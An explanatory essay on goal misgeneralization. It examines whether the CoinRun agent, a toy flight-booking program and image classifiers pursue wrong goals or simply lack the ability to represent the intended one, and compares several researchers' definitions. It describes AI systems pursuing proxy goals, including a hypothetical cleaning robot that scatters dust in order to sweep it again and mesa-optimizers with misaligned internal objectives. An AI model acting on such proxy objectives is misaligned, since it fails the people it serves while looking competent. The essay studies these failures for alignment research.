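# Whether a Goal Can Misgeneralize in an Agent That Cannot Represent the Intended Goal

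## The CoinRun agent and the question of what it could represent

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent when its circumstances change but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to fetch a coin, on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running skilfully to the right-hand end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses this example, describing how the agent "ignored the coin".

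Saying that the CoinRun agent ignored the coin assumes that it could detect the coin, which is not obvious. If it could not, perhaps its goal did not misgeneralize and it only lacked an ability. Researchers' definitions of goal misgeneralization differ on this point, and there is less evidence about what the agent could detect than the example's fame suggests.

The program is a reinforcement learning *agent*, which means that it picks actions in an environment and training makes the actions that lead to a higher numerical score, the reward, more likely. It uses a neural network that takes in a picture of the game and outputs a move. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets afterwards, such as coins in new places. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network can respond to, such as an object's colour or shape. Features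 can influence an agent's behaviour in ways its designers never chose. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to walk through mazes to an object of a particular colour and shape, then tested which of two objects they went for. Shape tended to influence the agents' choice more than colour did.

A *representation* of a thing is an internal state of the network that varies with that thing and that the rest of the network can use. A network may not represent everything in its input. The coin in CoinRun appears in the picture as a small yellow patch, but a network may have no internal state that changes when the patch moves.

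*Capability misgeneralization*, the more familiar failure, occurs when an agent loses under new conditions the competence it showed in training. Langosco and colleagues illustrate it in their conference slides with CoinRun itself, by corrupting the contrast of the agent's picture. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates both kinds of failure with an agent that has learned to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world. When its view is turned upside down, the agent gets stuck near the top of the map, which is classified in the paper as a capability failure. When paired with a guide that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still gets round obstacles skilfully but follows the guide all the way and loses points, which is classified as a goal failure.

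### The experiment

CoinRun is a side-scrolling game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past gaps, buzzsaws and moving enemies. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. For the test, they put the coin at a random spot that the agent could reach.

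On the test levels, the agent still cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin and continued to the end. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post from the year before the paper, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) reported that it took the coin only when it happened to run or jump into it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory, and their agent did the same. In the videos that accompany *Goal Misgeneralization*, it dodges the monsters and reaches the far end, then runs out of time with a reward of zero.

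In training, going right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so "go right" was a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that scores well because it coincides with the intended one. "Go to the wall" would also have fitted the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent kept going all 114 times it reached that wall.

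So the agent kept its skill but went to the wrong place, which is why the experiment became the model case. But when Langosco and colleagues explain goal failure in the paper's introduction, they write that an agent trained to pursue a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin when it ...", which sounds like a missing ability. A missing ability would not disqualify the example under their definition, but it might under that of Shah and colleagues, who also require that the agent be capable of the intended goal.

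### What the scores leave open

Measuring how often the agent collects the coin might settle the question, since an agent that responds to the coin at all should collect it more often than one that cannot detect it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* using Langosco and colleagues' method and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Most of those coins took no skill to get, because a coin lying somewhere on the way from left to right is hard to miss. A crude policy (a rule for choosing moves) that only ever moves right, sometimes with a jump, got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's margin of 3.63 percentage points could come from detecting the coin, but it could as easily come from dodging monsters and lava and so surviving long enough to reach more coins by chance. Armstrong and colleagues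 favour the second explanation, and they show their agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while a coin sits in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues instead estimated how often a policy that could not see the coin would hit it by accident, and found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such a policy would. This suggests that the agent responded to the coin a little, but the evidence is weak. They counted only runs where the agent missed the coin and reached the end, so deaths along the way lower the count even if the agent never detected the coin, unless the baseline also accounts for deaths.

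The cleanest comparison is the one Shah and colleagues made, because it changes one thing only. They took the agent they had trained with the coin at the end of the level and tested it with the coin invisible. Over 1,000 episodes its average reward was nearly identical to what it had earned with the coin in view. They infer that the agent collects coins by bumping into them on its way to the end, and it is hard to see what else would explain the result. (Their agent is not Langosco and colleagues' agent, so the small margin in the earlier experiment could still be real.)

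Even if that inference is right, it does not show whether the agent could detect the coin. An agent with no internal representation of the coin will score the same whether or not the coin is visible, and so will an agent that detects the coin but ignores it. Average reward would also miss a change of route that did not affect the agent's chance of hitting the coin.

A more careful behavioural test has the same problem. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an outcome is intended, roughly, when the agent would change its plan if that outcome were guaranteed anyway. The CoinRun agent would still head for the end of the level if the coin were guaranteed, so it correctly counts as not intending to get the coin. But an agent that cannot detect the coin would behave the same way, because it could not find out that the coin was guaranteed.

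The worry seems to be more than theoretical, because two CoinRun agents run past moved coins in much the same way, and one of them may well have a coin detector that the other lacks. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an agent trained with the coin at the end of every level, and found a feature in its network that responds strongly to coins and raises the network's estimate of its chances of success. jbkjr and Langosco later ran this agent on levels with moved coins, and it went past them just as their own agent had. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trained another CoinRun agent and added a helper program that decides when to call in an expert. A helper that read the raw picture called the expert when a coin appeared mid-level, while a helper that read only the agent's internal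 state called near ledges, regardless of the coin. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That goes a little beyond the result, since the internal state could contain a faint trace of the coin that the helper did not use.

### Four situations behind the same run

A skilful run past the coin is compatible with at least four states of affairs.

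1. The input lacks the target, meaning the thing the intended goal is about. Nothing in the picture depends on where the coin is, so no network could find the coin from that picture.
2. The network could not encode the target. The coin is in the picture, but no setting of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) would give it an internal state that tracks the coin.
3. The network could have encoded the target, but training did not teach it to.
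4. The network encodes the target and does not act on it.

Shah and colleagues deliberately removed the coin from the agent's input by making it invisible, but the coin can also be missing in ordinary play. The agent sees only a window around itself, so a coin far ahead is out of view. An agent without memory, like the one Langosco and colleagues trained, also loses a coin as soon as it leaves the window. The same agent can therefore have the coin in its input at some points in a level and not at others, so a run past a coin proves little unless somebody checks that the coin was on screen.

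CoinRun is a poor example of a network that could not represent its intended goal, because agents of the same design learn to fetch the coin when some training levels put it elsewhere. A toy program from Shah and colleagues is a better example. It books flights for a user by scoring each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether any of it is at night. The score is a weighted sum of these three numbers, with weights fitted to the user's past choices. No choice of weights would make the program pick the trip with the fewest daytime flights. That would require a fourth number, which the program's design does not include, even though the timetable shows the departure times.

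Trinh and colleagues' agent is the best candidate for one that training never taught to represent the intended goal. The coin was on screen, and that kind of network can learn to detect coins, but the agent could earn full reward by running to the right without telling the coin from the wall beside it.

It is unclear whether Hilton and colleagues' agent encodes the target and fails to act on it, although it first appears to. At one point their network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as if it were a coin. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, no feature picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. Coins turned up in several features, mixed in with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and they called the results "somewhat inconclusive". Perhaps the network detects a coin beside a wall rather than coins in general.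 Such a detector would not help the agent find a coin in the middle of a level, and an agent with nothing better has, for the purposes of the intended goal, never learned the target.

These differences matter for repairing the agent. Training on more varied levels may fix an agent that never learned to detect coins, but it will not help one whose camera does not show them.

### The coin-blind agent

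A hypothetical *coin-blind agent* is a useful test of whether a goal can misgeneralize when the agent cannot represent it. This agent plays CoinRun as well as the real agents do, avoids the same obstacles, and reaches the right-hand end, but none of its internal states vary with the coin's position. This could be because the coin is missing from the image it receives, because its network is too limited to represent the coin, or because it never learned to during training.

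Hilton and colleagues came close to building such an agent, with buzzsaws in place of coins. They edited the weights by hand so that the buzzsaw feature no longer reached the later layers of the network. Over 10,000 levels, failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes barely changed. So an agent can lose much of its ability to detect one kind of object and keep the rest of its skill, which is all we have to imagine for the coin-blind agent. But the edited agent was only partly blind. When they made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edited agent must still have been detecting buzzsaws some other way. The coin-blind agent is blind by stipulation, but showing that a real agent is blind to an object takes much more than finding one detector missing.

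The coin-blind agent heads for the right-hand end and gets there, so some people will be inclined to say it has the wrong goal. Others will reply that it never had the ability to fetch a coin. With a real agent, this argument is premature until someone has found out which of the four situations the agent is in.

The checks follow the order of the list because each presupposes a favourable answer to the one before. There is no point in searching a network for a coin that its input never contained, or in asking why it doesn't use a coin that it never learned to detect. The earlier checks also tend to take less work. Anyone who has the code can inspect the input image and the network's design, whereas the later checks require reading the network's internal states or training it further.

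## Which definitions require the agent to be capable of the intended goal

If these checks show that an agent could not tell where the coin was, whether its goal misgeneralized still depends on the definition. The usual definitions all require the agent to do badly at the intended goal in new conditions while staying competent at something. For most of them, competence at any other goal is enough. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal, and an agent that cannot detect the coin probably is not.

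### Competence at some other goal

Langosco and colleagues define a policy's goal as misgeneralizing if the policy earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks more like pursuing a goal than following a fixed rule. This definition requires a way to tell the two apart, which Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) had worked out in *Agents and Devices*. They call a system a device if a mapping from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if its behaviour is easier to describe by what it maximizes. A falling stone is easiest to predict as a device. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easiest to predict by assuming that it aims to win, even though it only reacts to the current board. A thermostat could be described as either.

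The method needs only behaviour. It takes a trajectory, meaning the sequence of positions and moves in one run, and compares two probabilities:

P(trajectory, if an agent) = the sum, over all goals R, of prior(R) × P(trajectory given R)

P(trajectory, if a device) = the sum, over all fixed policies d, of prior(d) × P(trajectory given d)

The prior of a goal is its weight before any behaviour is observed. P(trajectory given R) is high when a system pursuing R would make those moves. So the first sum is large when the moves serve some goal well and that goal's prior is not too low. If the first sum is larger than the second on average, and the test reward is low, the policy's goal has misgeneralized. Bayes' rule then gives an estimate of which goal the policy is pursuing.

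Langosco and colleagues checked this on a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote four movement rules instead of training agents, and computed both probabilities for the resulting trajectories. The candidate goals were all the squares a policy could reach. The candidate devices could react only to their own last move and the kind of cell in front of them. The table gives negative logarithms, so a lower number means a more probable trajectory.

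| Rule for moving | If an agent | If a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions: shortest path to the goal in its usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal failure: shortest path to the usual square after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random steps from a new starting point, unless they hit a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
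| Success: shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method sorts all four correctly, though the capability failure comes out as a device by a fairly thin margin.

The policy that Langosco and colleagues wrote to model goal misgeneralization takes the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, without using the goal's present position. They designed it to match the behavior of their trained maze agents, which may have been able to detect the cheese they ran past. The calculation would give the same answer whether or not the agents could detect it, because it doesn't take into account what else the policy could have done.

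This fits the reason they give for the distinction. An incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas one that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. That danger comes from competence at the wrong goal, and an agent can be highly competent at the wrong goal without being able to detect the right one.

The definition is harder to apply in general than in the grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For the games, they showed only that a plausible proxy goal exists. They also set no threshold for "low" reward, which matters in CoinRun, where Armstrong and colleagues' agent still got 59% of the randomly placed coins. The result depends, too, on which goals and devices the observer allows. A policy that only ever moves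 right is about as easy to describe by the rule "move right" as by the goal "reach the right-hand end", so it is a similar case to the thermostat. A real CoinRun policy is presumably closer to being an agent because of its skill in getting past monsters and gaps.

Two shorter definitions also include no condition about the intended goal except that the agent fails to pursue it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines goal misgeneralization as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons from its training data". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) applies the term when a policy's behaviour in new conditions competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one.

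Ngo and colleagues illustrate why the distinction matters with an agent that plans using one learned model to predict the consequences of its actions and another to predict the reward. Better predictions of consequences should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is wrong, they could make things worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A missing coin detector isn't clearly a fault in either model. PlaNet, a planning agent they also describe, has a third learned part, which turns the picture into an estimate of the current state. If that estimate leaves out the coin, better predictions of consequences will not help, and neither will a better reward model, since its only input is the estimate.

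### What counts as doing badly

Whether an agent does badly at the intended goal depends on the standard it is compared with, and the choice of standard can make a definition depend on the agent's abilities even if it doesn't mention them.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study mazes in which a mouse has to find cheese that usually lies in one corner. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is best for the proxy goal ("go to the corner") can fall short of the best score on the true goal by more than some amount C. They consider the case where a share α of the training levels is distinguishing and training reliably gets within ε of the best possible average score, with scores running from 0 to 1. They prove that if α is no larger than ε, training may produce a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal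 in deployment but falls short of the best score on the true goal by more than C times the share of distinguishing levels in deployment.

The comparison here is with the best of all possible policies, and in the main version of the theory every policy observes the whole level. The theory contains no networks, only policies that either respond to the cheese or don't, so it has no equivalent of a policy that is unable to represent the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat policies with a partial view separately, and in that case their guarantee for a better training method allows for the shortfall that no single policy could avoid.

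Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) make a different comparison in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent an agent's environment as a diagram of variables connected by arrows, and an arrow into the agent's decision means that the agent observes that variable. On their definition, an agent's goal misgeneralizes if three things hold:

- in the training conditions, its behaviour is optimal for the training objective;
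- in the new conditions, its behaviour is optimal for some other objective;
- in the new conditions, it scores far below the optimum for the training objective.

Optimal behaviour is a demanding requirement that no CoinRun agent would strictly meet, but "nearly optimal" keeps the idea. They require competence only at the other objective, and they take that competence in the new conditions to show that the failure is "not just a capability failure".

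However, their optimum is the best that a policy can do with the information the agent observes. If the picture never shows the coin, the best policy can't see it either, so an agent that runs to the right-hand end might score close to the optimum, in which case its goal has not misgeneralized. (A blind but thorough search of the level might collect many more coins, which would change the answer.) If the picture does show the coin, and the agent misses it because its network is too limited or never learned to detect it, the comparison is with a policy that uses the coin's position. The agent then scores far below the optimum, and its goal has misgeneralized. Friedl and colleagues wrote about whether AI systems answer questions honestly, not about coins, but their definition allows for an agent's missing input and not for its missing abilities.

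### Capability at the intended goal

Shah and colleagues say that a model is capable of a task in a given setting if quick tuning, such as a little extra training, would get it to perform the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. They say that its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the behaviour, without any tuning, as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization then occurs when, in the test setting, three things are true:

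- the model has the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal;
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They call their account of capability provisional and hope for a better one.

They state that the first condition goes beyond what Langosco and colleagues require, and that without it they would call the failure one of capability. They also state that the model need not represent a goal or desire to pursue it.

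Although this definition is otherwise about behaviour, its capability condition makes it matter whether the agent represents the target, which is different from representing the goal. An agent can behave as if it were after coins without any internal state that stands for "get the coin". But it can hardly be tuned quickly to fetch coins from arbitrary places if nothing in it varies with where they are.

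Shah and colleagues tie capabilities to settings, so "capability failure" can apply to an agent that has lost nothing. The coin-blind agent fetches the coin on the training levels, so it counts as capable of fetching the coin there, but not on levels with moved coins. If the capability is described as fetching the coin, it has failed to carry over, but if the agent's capabilities are described as running, jumping and dodging, all of them have carried over. Both descriptions are accurate, and much of the disagreement about the coin-blind agent comes from choosing one or the other.

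The paper's own examples meet the condition to different degrees. In one, an agent in a small grid world has to collect apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. It was trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and tested on episodes of 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. It did eat some apples, so it was clearly capable of collecting them, and the condition is easy to accept in this case.

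It is less clear whether the agent that follows its guide round the coloured spheres in the wrong order is capable of the intended goal. The paper lists its capabilities as getting around the environment and imitating another agent. To achieve the intended goal, it would also have to work out from the reward it loses that the order was wrong, and explore to find the right one. The paper points out that the agent receives its past reward as an input, so noticing the mistake is "straightforward in principle". That shows that the network receives the information, but not that it can use it.

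### The flight-booking program

The toy program that books flights shows where the capability condition makes a difference, because we can list everything the program could do. It books the trip with the highest weighted sum of cost, number of stops and a night-flight value, which is 1 if any flight is at night and 0 otherwise.

Shah and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, whose true preferences correspond to the weights [-1, -5, -3] on cost, stops and night flights. She dislikes all three, stops most of all. The program sees two of her past choices, each among three trips, and looks for weights that would reproduce them. It happens to find [1, -5, 2]. Because these weights reproduce both choices, the program has no reason to look further.

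| Trip | Cost | Stops | Night flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, booked | 7 | 0 | 1 | -10 | 9 |
| First choice, rejected | 4 | 1 | 1 | -12 | 1 |
| First choice, rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 | -13 | 3 |
| Second choice, booked | 8 | 0 | 1 | -11 | 10 |
| Second choice, rejected | 5 | 1 | 1 | -13 | 2 |
| Second choice, rejected | 7 | 1 | 0 | -12 | 2 |

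Both sets of weights rank Alice's trip first in every choice, because she always booked the only nonstop trip and both sets subtract 5 points for a stop. That penalty is large enough to put her trip first whether the weights for cost and night flights are positive or negative. In the test, the program books the trip that Alice would have liked least.

Shah and colleagues count changing this program's weights directly as quick tuning. Somebody could set them to [-1, -5, -3], so the program is capable of serving Alice, and its goal has misgeneralized. The goal has also misgeneralized under Langosco and colleagues' definition, if we extend that definition from games to bookings and treat each booking as a one-step run, because the reward is low and the program reliably maximizes something else.

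Now give the program to a user who wants as few daytime flights as possible, which is the goal that Shah and colleagues name as beyond it. This user could have made the same two choices as Alice. The booked trips were single night flights with no daytime leg at all, and we can suppose that every rejected trip had at least one. Training on these choices could therefore produce the same weights, [1, -5, 2]. The new user then asks for a booking from three trips that all cost 6:

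- a daytime flight without stops, which the program describes as (6, 0, 0);
- a trip with one stop and both legs at night, described as (6, 1, 1);
- a trip with one stop, one leg at night and one by day, also described as (6, 1, 1).

The user wants the trip with both legs at night. The learned weights give the trips 6, 3 and 3 points, so the program books the daytime flight. Changing the weights can stop it from doing that, but cannot make it reliably book the right trip, because the two trips with a stop have identical descriptions and both score 6a + b + c whatever the weights a, b and c are. At best, the program could pick between them at random.

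On the definition of Shah and colleagues, this is a capability failure. On that of Langosco and colleagues, it is still goal misgeneralization, as long as the program goes on competently booking trips with few stops while the user's real wish goes unmet. The program and its weights are the same as in Alice's case. Only the user's wish has changed, and with it the verdict under one definition and not the other. (If the list contained only the two indistinguishable trips, the program would fall back on some tie-breaking rule, such as taking whichever came first. That looks like a device, so it would not be goal misgeneralization on either definition.)

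The information is missing because of how the program summarizes the timetable. If the third number counted night legs, the number of daytime legs would be stops plus one minus night legs, and the weights [0, -1, 1] would rank every trip correctly. With the yes-or-no value, the same weights still rank trips correctly as long as no trip has more than one night leg. The program can therefore represent a good approximation to the user's goal that fails only when some trips have more than one. Whether it is "capable" of the goal then depends on how common those trips are in the test setting, since the definition requires only that it perform the task well there.

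### Image classifiers

Shah and colleagues also apply their definition to four image classifiers from earlier research that had learned misleading cues. A program for spotting skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Another, for diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, was more likely to find it in images from hospitals whose patients were sicker. A third, meant to tell wolves from huskies, learned to answer "wolf" whenever there was snow, because all its training pictures of wolves had snow in them. The fourth supposedly identified criminals from their faces but may have been detecting whether people were smiling.

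For each case, their table lists the intended goal, the misgeneralized goal and the capabilities, which are always "Image feature detection". This is too general to show that the capability condition holds. A network that detects rulers detects image features, but it may have nothing that responds to tumours. The wolf classifier based its answer only on the snow, and it may or may not have had an internal state that distinguished the animals. If it had none, and could not quickly acquire one, its error should count as a capability failure under the definition that the table is meant to illustrate.

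The criminality case is the hardest to defend. Shah and colleagues say they do not endorse the research, and there is no good reason to think a photograph of a face shows whether somebody is a criminal. If it does not, no amount of tuning would make any network capable of the intended goal. The program could at most be competent at the wrong goal, which would count as goal misgeneralization only under a definition without the capability condition.

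This suggests that even the proposers of the capability condition did not always check it, though it doesn't make their definition wrong. Anyone who uses the definition to classify a failure has to supply evidence of capability that the published example may not contain.

### Approximate alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers systems that cannot represent the intended goal, and treats this as a problem with their goals. The paper uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches among possible actions or plans for the one that scores highest on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone can't make something a mesa-optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so.

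A mesa-optimizer may have an internal objective that agrees with the training objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere. This can happen through proxy alignment, in which the system pursues something related to the training objective. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. In training, this keeps the floor clean. If the robot later gets the chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again, it will.

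In approximate alignment, the internal objective is roughly the same function as the training objective, and the two differ because the system has to represent the objective inside itself. If the network cannot represent the training objective perfectly, even the best possible training leaves some error. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a system which cannot faithfully represent the training objective can be "only approximately aligned". They expect networks with more capacity to have less of this problem, though more capacity also makes a mesa-optimizer more likely to arise.

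The flight-booking program can illustrate both proxy and approximate alignment, because its designers built in the search and left only the objective to be learned. The weights [1, -5, 2] are proxy-aligned with Alice. Avoiding stops raises both her score and the program's, and none of her training choices distinguished between the two. The weights [0, -1, 1] are approximately aligned with the user who dislikes daytime flights. They represent that user's preference as well as three numbers can, and the program's errors on trips with two night legs come from the limits of that representation.

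When an agent cannot represent the intended goal, Shah and colleagues classify its failure as one of capability rather than of goals. Hubinger and colleagues instead treat that inability as one reason a system ends up with the wrong objective.

The two accounts are less directly opposed than they sound. Approximate alignment concerns the objective, but an agent can also fail the capability condition for reasons unrelated to its objective. A blindfolded person who wants a coin, and has always found it at the far end of the room, will walk there with exactly the right goal but no way to see the coin. Similarly, an agent might accurately represent the goal "touch the coin" but have no internal state that varies with the coin's location. Calling that approximate alignment would be a mistake.

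### The coin-blind agent under each definition

The verdict on the coin-blind agent depends on the definition and also, for some definitions, on why the agent is blind.

| Definition | The picture does not show the coin | The network is too limited | The network never learned to detect coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | Goal failure | Goal failure | Goal failure |
| Friedl and colleagues | Not a goal failure, unless a blind search would get far more coins | Goal failure | Goal failure |
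| Shah and colleagues | Capability failure | Capability failure | Depends on how quickly extra training would teach it |
| Hubinger and colleagues, if the agent searches | Unclear, since the objective may be correct | Proxy alignment, and at best approximate alignment | Proxy alignment |

Hubinger and colleagues' term "proxy alignment" describes the coin-blind agent better than "approximate alignment", even when the network's limits rule out a closer objective. "Go to the right-hand end" is not roughly the same function as "get the coin", because the two lead to different behaviour whenever the coin moves. The whole row for Hubinger and colleagues also assumes that the agent carries out some kind of search. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate this, and that goals can misgeneralize without it. If the agent merely reacts to each picture, Hubinger and colleagues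 would say it has only a behavioural objective, the objective that its behaviour appears to serve. In that case, their framework takes the question no further than Langosco and colleagues do.

The entry that depends on extra training matters most in practice, because the most common kind of coin-blind agent is probably a network that could have learned to detect coins but didn't. Under the definition of Shah and colleagues, nobody can classify such an agent by watching it play. If it starts fetching moved coins after a little training on them, it was already capable and its goal misgeneralized. If it needs about as much training as a new network would, it lacked the capability.

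## Checking whether the agent's inputs and network could carry the target

Retraining an agent cannot work if its observations never depended on the target, or if no setting of its network's weights could encode the target. Checking for both problems first can save time.

### Identical observations

A policy turns the agent's observations into probabilities for its moves. If two situations produce the same observations, the policy gives each move the same probability in both, even if the coin is ahead of the agent in one and behind it in the other. This is true whatever the weights are and however long the agent trained.

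For an agent with memory, the whole sequence of observations since the run began has to match across target positions, because the agent might still respond to a coin that is no longer in view. A tester can check this by replaying the same moves with the target in a different place and comparing the two sequences number by number.

Imagine an agent in front of two closed rooms, one of which contains a prize. It can enter one room, and earns 1 if the prize is there. The rooms always look the same from outside. The prize is in the left room 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. All a policy can do is enter the left room with some probability q:

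average reward in training = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

average reward in testing = 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

The training score is highest at q = 1, where the agent always goes left and earns 0.9 on average. The same policy earns 0.1 on average in testing. The two averages add up to 1 for every q, so a policy that scores higher in training scores lower in testing by the same amount. The agent had no cue that it should change its behavior.

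An agent whose only goal was to get the prize would also go left every time after the same training. Going left in the test therefore doesn't show that the agent's goal is to go left when it should be to get the prize.

Comparing this agent with the best policy for the test conditions is unfair, because that policy is best only for somebody who already knows that the odds have flipped. The policy always goes right and earns 0.9, so the agent seems to fall short by 0.8. Under Friedl and colleagues' definition, which uses this comparison, the agent's goal would count as misgeneralized, with "enter the left room" as the other objective.

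Observations can also depend only weakly on the target. Suppose there is a lamp outside each room, and the lit one marks the correct room 70% of the time. The agent passes the input check because its observations now vary with the target. But when the right-hand lamp is lit in training, the prize is still in the left room 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 against 0.1 × 0.7), so the best policy in training ignores the lamps. In testing, following them would have earned 0.7 instead of 0.1. Following the lamps would be the best policy in training only if they were correct more than 90% of the time.

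### An agent that received the correction

The agent choosing between the two rooms could work out where the prize is if the prize stayed put, the agent got a second try, and its observations included the reward from the first. If it found the first room empty, it could infer that the prize was in the other. The agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* that follows a guide round coloured spheres could use its rewards in a similar way to infer its target.

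The correct order of the spheres is random in each episode. The agent earns a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each wrong sphere, so it can find the order by trial and error, or it can follow a partner that visits the spheres correctly. In training, the partner was always right but sometimes disappeared partway through an episode, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. In the test, when the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent did far worse than a policy that moves at random.

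Runs with the good partner and the bad one may look alike until the first penalty, but they differ afterward because the agent's input included its past reward. The failure was therefore not due to missing input. But training encouraged the agent to track its partner more than to use the penalty, because an extra objective trained it to predict where the partner was, while a penalty in training never meant that the partner was wrong. The agent's developers have suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns to be selective about whom it follows. This would also test whether a network of this design can be selective.

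### Training a sibling network

Researchers can check whether the agent's inputs and network could carry the target by training a second network of the same design under conditions that separate the target from the proxy. If the second network goes to the target wherever it is, its moves depend on the target's position. Observations affect those moves only through the network's internal states, so some of those states must also vary with the target's position.

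The network designs used on CoinRun pass this check easily. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents that differed in how often the coin was in a random place. Moving the coin in 2% of training levels, or about 2,000 of the usual 100,000, greatly reduced how often the agent missed a moved coin and ran on to the end. Moving it in more levels helped further. They also recorded how often the agents died or got stuck on levels like those in training. This matters because an agent that learned to find coins but could no longer clear gaps would not show that the design can do both.

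Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position differently, by spreading it over the rightmost 20% of the level. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level. None of its training levels had a coin in the other 80%, so it must have learned something about the coin itself, not just more places to go.

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of maze agents, placing the cheese at random within a region around the top-right corner and making the region larger from one agent to the next. The agents relied on location unless the region was quite large. Someone who tried only a small region might have wrongly concluded that the network could not represent the cheese.

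Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how much variety an agent needs in three small grid worlds, each with its own proxy goal. They set the share of training levels that separate the proxy from the true goal to values between 0.001% and 10%, and also to 0% and 100% for comparison. Standard training draws levels at random from this mixture.

| Task | Proxy goal | Share of separating levels that standard training needed |
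|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys, even more than there are chests to open | About 10% |

They compared this with training based on regret, which is the difference between what the best policy would earn on a level and what the agent earns. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high and gives it more of them. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary soon gives it many more such levels. In the corner task, every regret-based method they tried succeeded when 1% of the levels separated the goals. The strongest method succeeded in all three tasks at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000, but it could compute the best possible score for each level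 exactly, which is not usually possible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran these experiments to compare training methods, but since they kept the same general network design throughout, the experiments also work as capacity checks. They also show that a sibling may fail because of its training rather than its design. In the keys-and-chests task, one regret-based method did worse than standard training, although the network was clearly capable of the task, since other training methods succeeded. The method had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score so far. High scores are hard to reach by chance when there are few chests, so the estimates were poor and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

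Passing this check can also be a matter of degree. Researchers tested trained agents on one maze with the cheese in 122 different places. With better training methods, or more training levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy, the agent could find the cheese in more of those places.

No training method can make up for an input that lacks the target. For agents that observe the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any new mixture of levels. For agents with a partial view, the guarantee also allows for unavoidable regret. In the example with two rooms, going left with probability q gives a regret of 1 − q when the prize is on the left and q when it is on the right, so the worst case is smallest at q = 0.5. An agent trained to minimize worst-case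 regret would therefore go left half the time and earn 0.5 in testing, where always going right would earn 0.9. The difference of 0.4 equals the allowance.

If another agent with the same design learns to pursue the target, then the design can encode the target. This doesn't show that the failed agent encoded it, because the two networks have different weights, and the weights determine what the internal states track. In CoinRun, other agents with the same design learned to pursue the coin, so the network could represent it. The agent that ran past the coin may never have learned to detect coins, or it may have detected them without acting on that information.

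### Limits that make a proxy goal worth having

The flight-booking program gives trips with the same three numbers the same score whatever its weights, so nobody needs to train a sibling. The argument from identical observations applies here inside the program instead of at its input. It also applies to any narrow stage in a network. If two inputs produce the same state at that stage and nothing bypasses it, the network produces the same output for both.

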